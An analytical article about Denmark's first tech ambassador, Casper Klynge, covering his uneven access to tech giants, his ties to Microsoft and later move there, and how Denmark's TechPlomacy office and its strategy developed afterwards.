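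The fullest account of Klynge's difficulties is Satariano's 2019 New York Times profile, *The World's First Ambassador to the Tech Industry*. After two years, Klynge had never met Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, Sundar Pichai of Google or Tim Cook of Apple. He needed nine months to get a meeting with a senior executive at one of the biggest companies, which he declined to name. He arrived expecting to discuss agreed subjects, including tax, cybersecurity and misinformation, but the company offered him a tour of its headquarters. The executive eventually appeared, complained briefly about European regulation, said there was no time for the meeting and left. As Klynge was leaving, the executive phoned and asked him to wait. Klynge thought the executive might have reconsidered, but the executive only wanted to give him a bag with a company T-shirt and cap.

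Klynge told Rubin and Bojesen that the nine-month wait was "a real democratic problem", because he had wanted to raise issues that were high priorities for the Danish government. He also said the company was in Silicon Valley, so it was probably not Microsoft, which is based near Seattle.

When senior people would not see him, Klynge spoke to lower-ranking employees, former employees, smaller competitors and civil society groups. They were probably good sources for his cables to Copenhagen, but a junior employee could not make commitments on Google's behalf.

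He had some success with the less welcoming companies. After a terrorist killed a Danish citizen in Morocco in 2018, he quickly reached representatives of Facebook and Google to get them to remove a video of the attack, though that is a much easier thing to ask of a company than paying more tax. A Facebook spokesman told Satariano that the company had needed a few meetings to understand Klynge's role but now had "a good and constructive dialogue" with him.

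Klynge indicated to Politiken that he had found it difficult to have meaningful discussions with the tech companies as ambassador, according to The Copenhagen Post's *Denmark to get new tech ambassador*. The article paraphrases his remark without naming any companies, so it is unclear whether he meant Microsoft too.

### Relations with Microsoft

In 2018, Klynge singled out Brad Smith as an accessible executive willing to work publicly on the industry's problems. In the New York Times profile, Smith said that he spoke regularly with Klynge and that Klynge's appointment gave Denmark "outsized influence". He called Klynge "one of the best-informed people possible" on technology issues. Four and a half months later, Microsoft announced that Klynge would work for Smith.

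Comparing Smith with Zuckerberg, Pichai and Cook is a little unfair, because they were chief executives. Smith was Microsoft's president, and dealing with governments was a large part of his job. Pressman and Lashinsky (2019), in *The Unusualness of Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella*, call him the company's "chief global diplomat". The New York Times has called him "a de facto ambassador for the technology industry at large", according to CSIS's *Brad Smith*. Klynge therefore had a natural and very senior counterpart at Microsoft.

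Microsoft probably also had less to fear from talking with Klynge. He told Rubin and Bojesen that companies with data-driven business models had been especially critical of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. He also pressed companies about misinformation, terrorist content and deepfakes (realistic fake video or audio made with AI), which were mainly problems for social media platforms. Microsoft owned LinkedIn and the Bing search engine, but it earned most of its money from software and cloud services, so it could agree with much of what Klynge wanted without changing its main business.

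The clearest example of the office working with Microsoft is a bus tour of Silicon Valley in April 2019. Denmark and Australia brought envoys from more than 20 countries to San Francisco and took them to meet companies including Microsoft, Facebook, Apple, Google and Symantec. Klynge said the envoys wanted to learn how the industry saw technology and cyber threats, and to send it a joint message about taking responsibility. Microsoft was only one of the companies they met, so the tour does not show a special partnership. Klynge's regular talks with Smith are better evidence of closeness.

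### Access and leverage

Uneven access may have drawn the post towards the company that welcomed it most. A diplomat who waits nine months to meet one executive but can easily talk to another will probably spend more time with the second and hear more of that company's side. This fits what Klynge and Smith said about each other. But access alone does not lead to a job. Klynge did not go to work for Tencent, although he told Satariano he was surprised to find Chinese companies more open than American ones to discussing political issues.

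A different explanation is that the post had too little leverage over both the companies and its own ambassador. Explaining why Denmark needed allies, Klynge told VentureBeat, "We'll never win the fight with the big tech companies." He thought executives would behave more maturely only under pressure from governments, the media, civil society and perhaps their own employees. Denmark had fewer than 0.3 percent of Facebook's users, so the company had little commercial reason to worry about offending it.

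Denmark's best leverage came through the EU, where it has a say in laws on privacy, competition and content. Even this was awkward for Klynge, who often had to explain to executives that he worked separately from Margrethe Vestager. Vestager, a Danish politician, was then the EU's top antitrust enforcer and had fined technology companies billions of dollars. His explanation may have put the executives at ease, but it also made clear that he could not fine them.

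The post's weak leverage over companies explains the T-shirt and cap better than it explains Klynge's move. Nicholas Banasevic also ended up at Microsoft, and he came from a Commission department that could impose binding decisions on the company. More power over companies would therefore not necessarily have helped Denmark keep Klynge. An attractive next posting, better pay or a rule about leaving might have kept him. Klynge said he could not have afforded to live in Silicon Valley without housing from the Danish government, which suggests how hard it would be for a foreign ministry to outbid the industry.

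The two explanations are most convincing together. The office could not summon companies, so it depended on their willingness to talk, and Microsoft was willing. That makes it unsurprising that Smith knew Klynge well enough to want to hire him, but it doesn't show that the office treated Microsoft more leniently than other companies.

### A "tech version 2.0"

Klynge left the post at the end of February 2020. Nearly six months later, Jeppe Kofod, Denmark's foreign minister since 2019, named Anne Marie Engtoft as his successor. The Copenhagen Post reported that Kofod also called for a new strategy and "a tech version 2.0", with clearer goals for getting the tech giants to behave as good citizens.

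In the remarks the paper quoted, Kofod did not connect this to Klynge's departure. He was also using tougher language before the move. "We've been too naïve for too long about the tech revolution," he told Satariano in 2019, while Klynge was still ambassador.

Engtoft, who now uses the surname Engtoft Meldgaard, became the youngest ambassador in Danish history at 33. She had spent three years at the World Economic Forum, which runs the annual meeting of political and business leaders in Davos. She worked there on getting technology companies, governments and civil society to cooperate, according to the World Economic Forum's *Anne Marie Meldgaard*. If Kofod had mainly worried that the post was too close to companies, he might have picked a competition lawyer or a former regulator.

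The new strategy came out in February 2021 and ran to 2023. It called on companies to take responsibility in proportion to their size and impact, and to give citizens and parliaments more say over technology, according to Digital Watch's *Denmark's Tech Diplomacy Strategy* (2021). The foreign ministry would also set up a council to advise the ambassador. Engtoft Meldgaard wrote that the strategy had 21 public performance indicators.

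Outsiders can judge the office more easily against published targets than against a general wish to include more people in discussions. But targets would not reveal whether an ambassador was getting too friendly with one company, and neither targets nor an advisory council would stop an ambassador from taking a job in the industry.

The companies may have become more attentive. According to an August 2021 Politiken headline, included in *TechPlomacy in the news* from the Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador, tech giants said they listened when Denmark spoke, even at the very top. This is weak evidence that they did anything differently, because companies have good reason to say this to a Danish newspaper.

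The ministry later moved the ambassador's base from Silicon Valley to Copenhagen. Its stated reason was that the challenges of new technology extended far beyond the American West Coast (Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador, *Denmark Seeks to Strengthen European Tech Diplomacy and Global Engagement*). The relocation also put some distance between the ambassador and the companies, whether or not the ministry intended this.

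The Danish foreign ministry's later *Strategy for Denmark's Tech Diplomacy*, apparently from 2024, added the goal of European technology companies being able to compete globally. It also raised concerns about microchip supply chains. An ambassador with that brief may have to ask American companies for cooperation while helping their European rivals.

In 2026 the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs still describes both of the office's original aims. The office builds relationships with companies, "like any embassy", but also works on platform accountability and insists on transparency. Coalitions have become a bigger part of its work. Denmark and Australia lead a global network of cyber and tech ambassadors, and more than 30 countries attend an annual retreat.

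It is not entirely clear whether Engtoft Meldgaard is still in the post. The heading of an undated World Economic Forum profile lists her as chief commercial officer of Sparrow Quantum, a Danish quantum technology company, but the biography below it describes her as tech ambassador. An organisation chart from the Danish foreign ministry, apparently dated August 2026, still lists her as in charge of TechPlomacy. If she has moved to Sparrow Quantum, Denmark's first two tech ambassadors will both have left for technology companies, although Sparrow Quantum is not one of the giants the post was created to deal with.

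### Companies as participants in diplomacy

More than two dozen countries have now appointed tech diplomats, and scholars have begun to study what they do. In *Studying Tech Diplomacy*, Bjola and Kornprobst (2025) define tech diplomacy as "polylateral", meaning that it involves more than states. At a minimum, it consists of encounters between states and technology companies. Bjola and Kornprobst argue that companies belong in it because their expertise makes them more powerful than most states, "whether we like it or not".

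On this view, an official who moves from a foreign ministry to Microsoft arguably stays in the same field, which supports Klynge's claim of continuity. Patricia Gruver-Barr, co-founder of the Tech Diplomacy Network, similarly told the World Economic Forum (2023) that people now see the private sector and civil society as actors in tech diplomacy.

The definition also makes meeting companies a tech ambassador's job, so the ambassador cannot keep a distance by avoiding them. But a company that takes part in diplomacy is not necessarily neutral or a partner, since states often take part as opponents. Bjola and Kornprobst ask whether powerful actors get their way through "sticks and carrots" or whether the participants persuade each other, and they note that smaller states can find it hard to stand their ground against tech giants.

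Companies can use job offers as an incentive for diplomats much more easily than countries can. Denmark's ambassador to France is unlikely to go on to run part of the French foreign ministry, however well the two governments get on.
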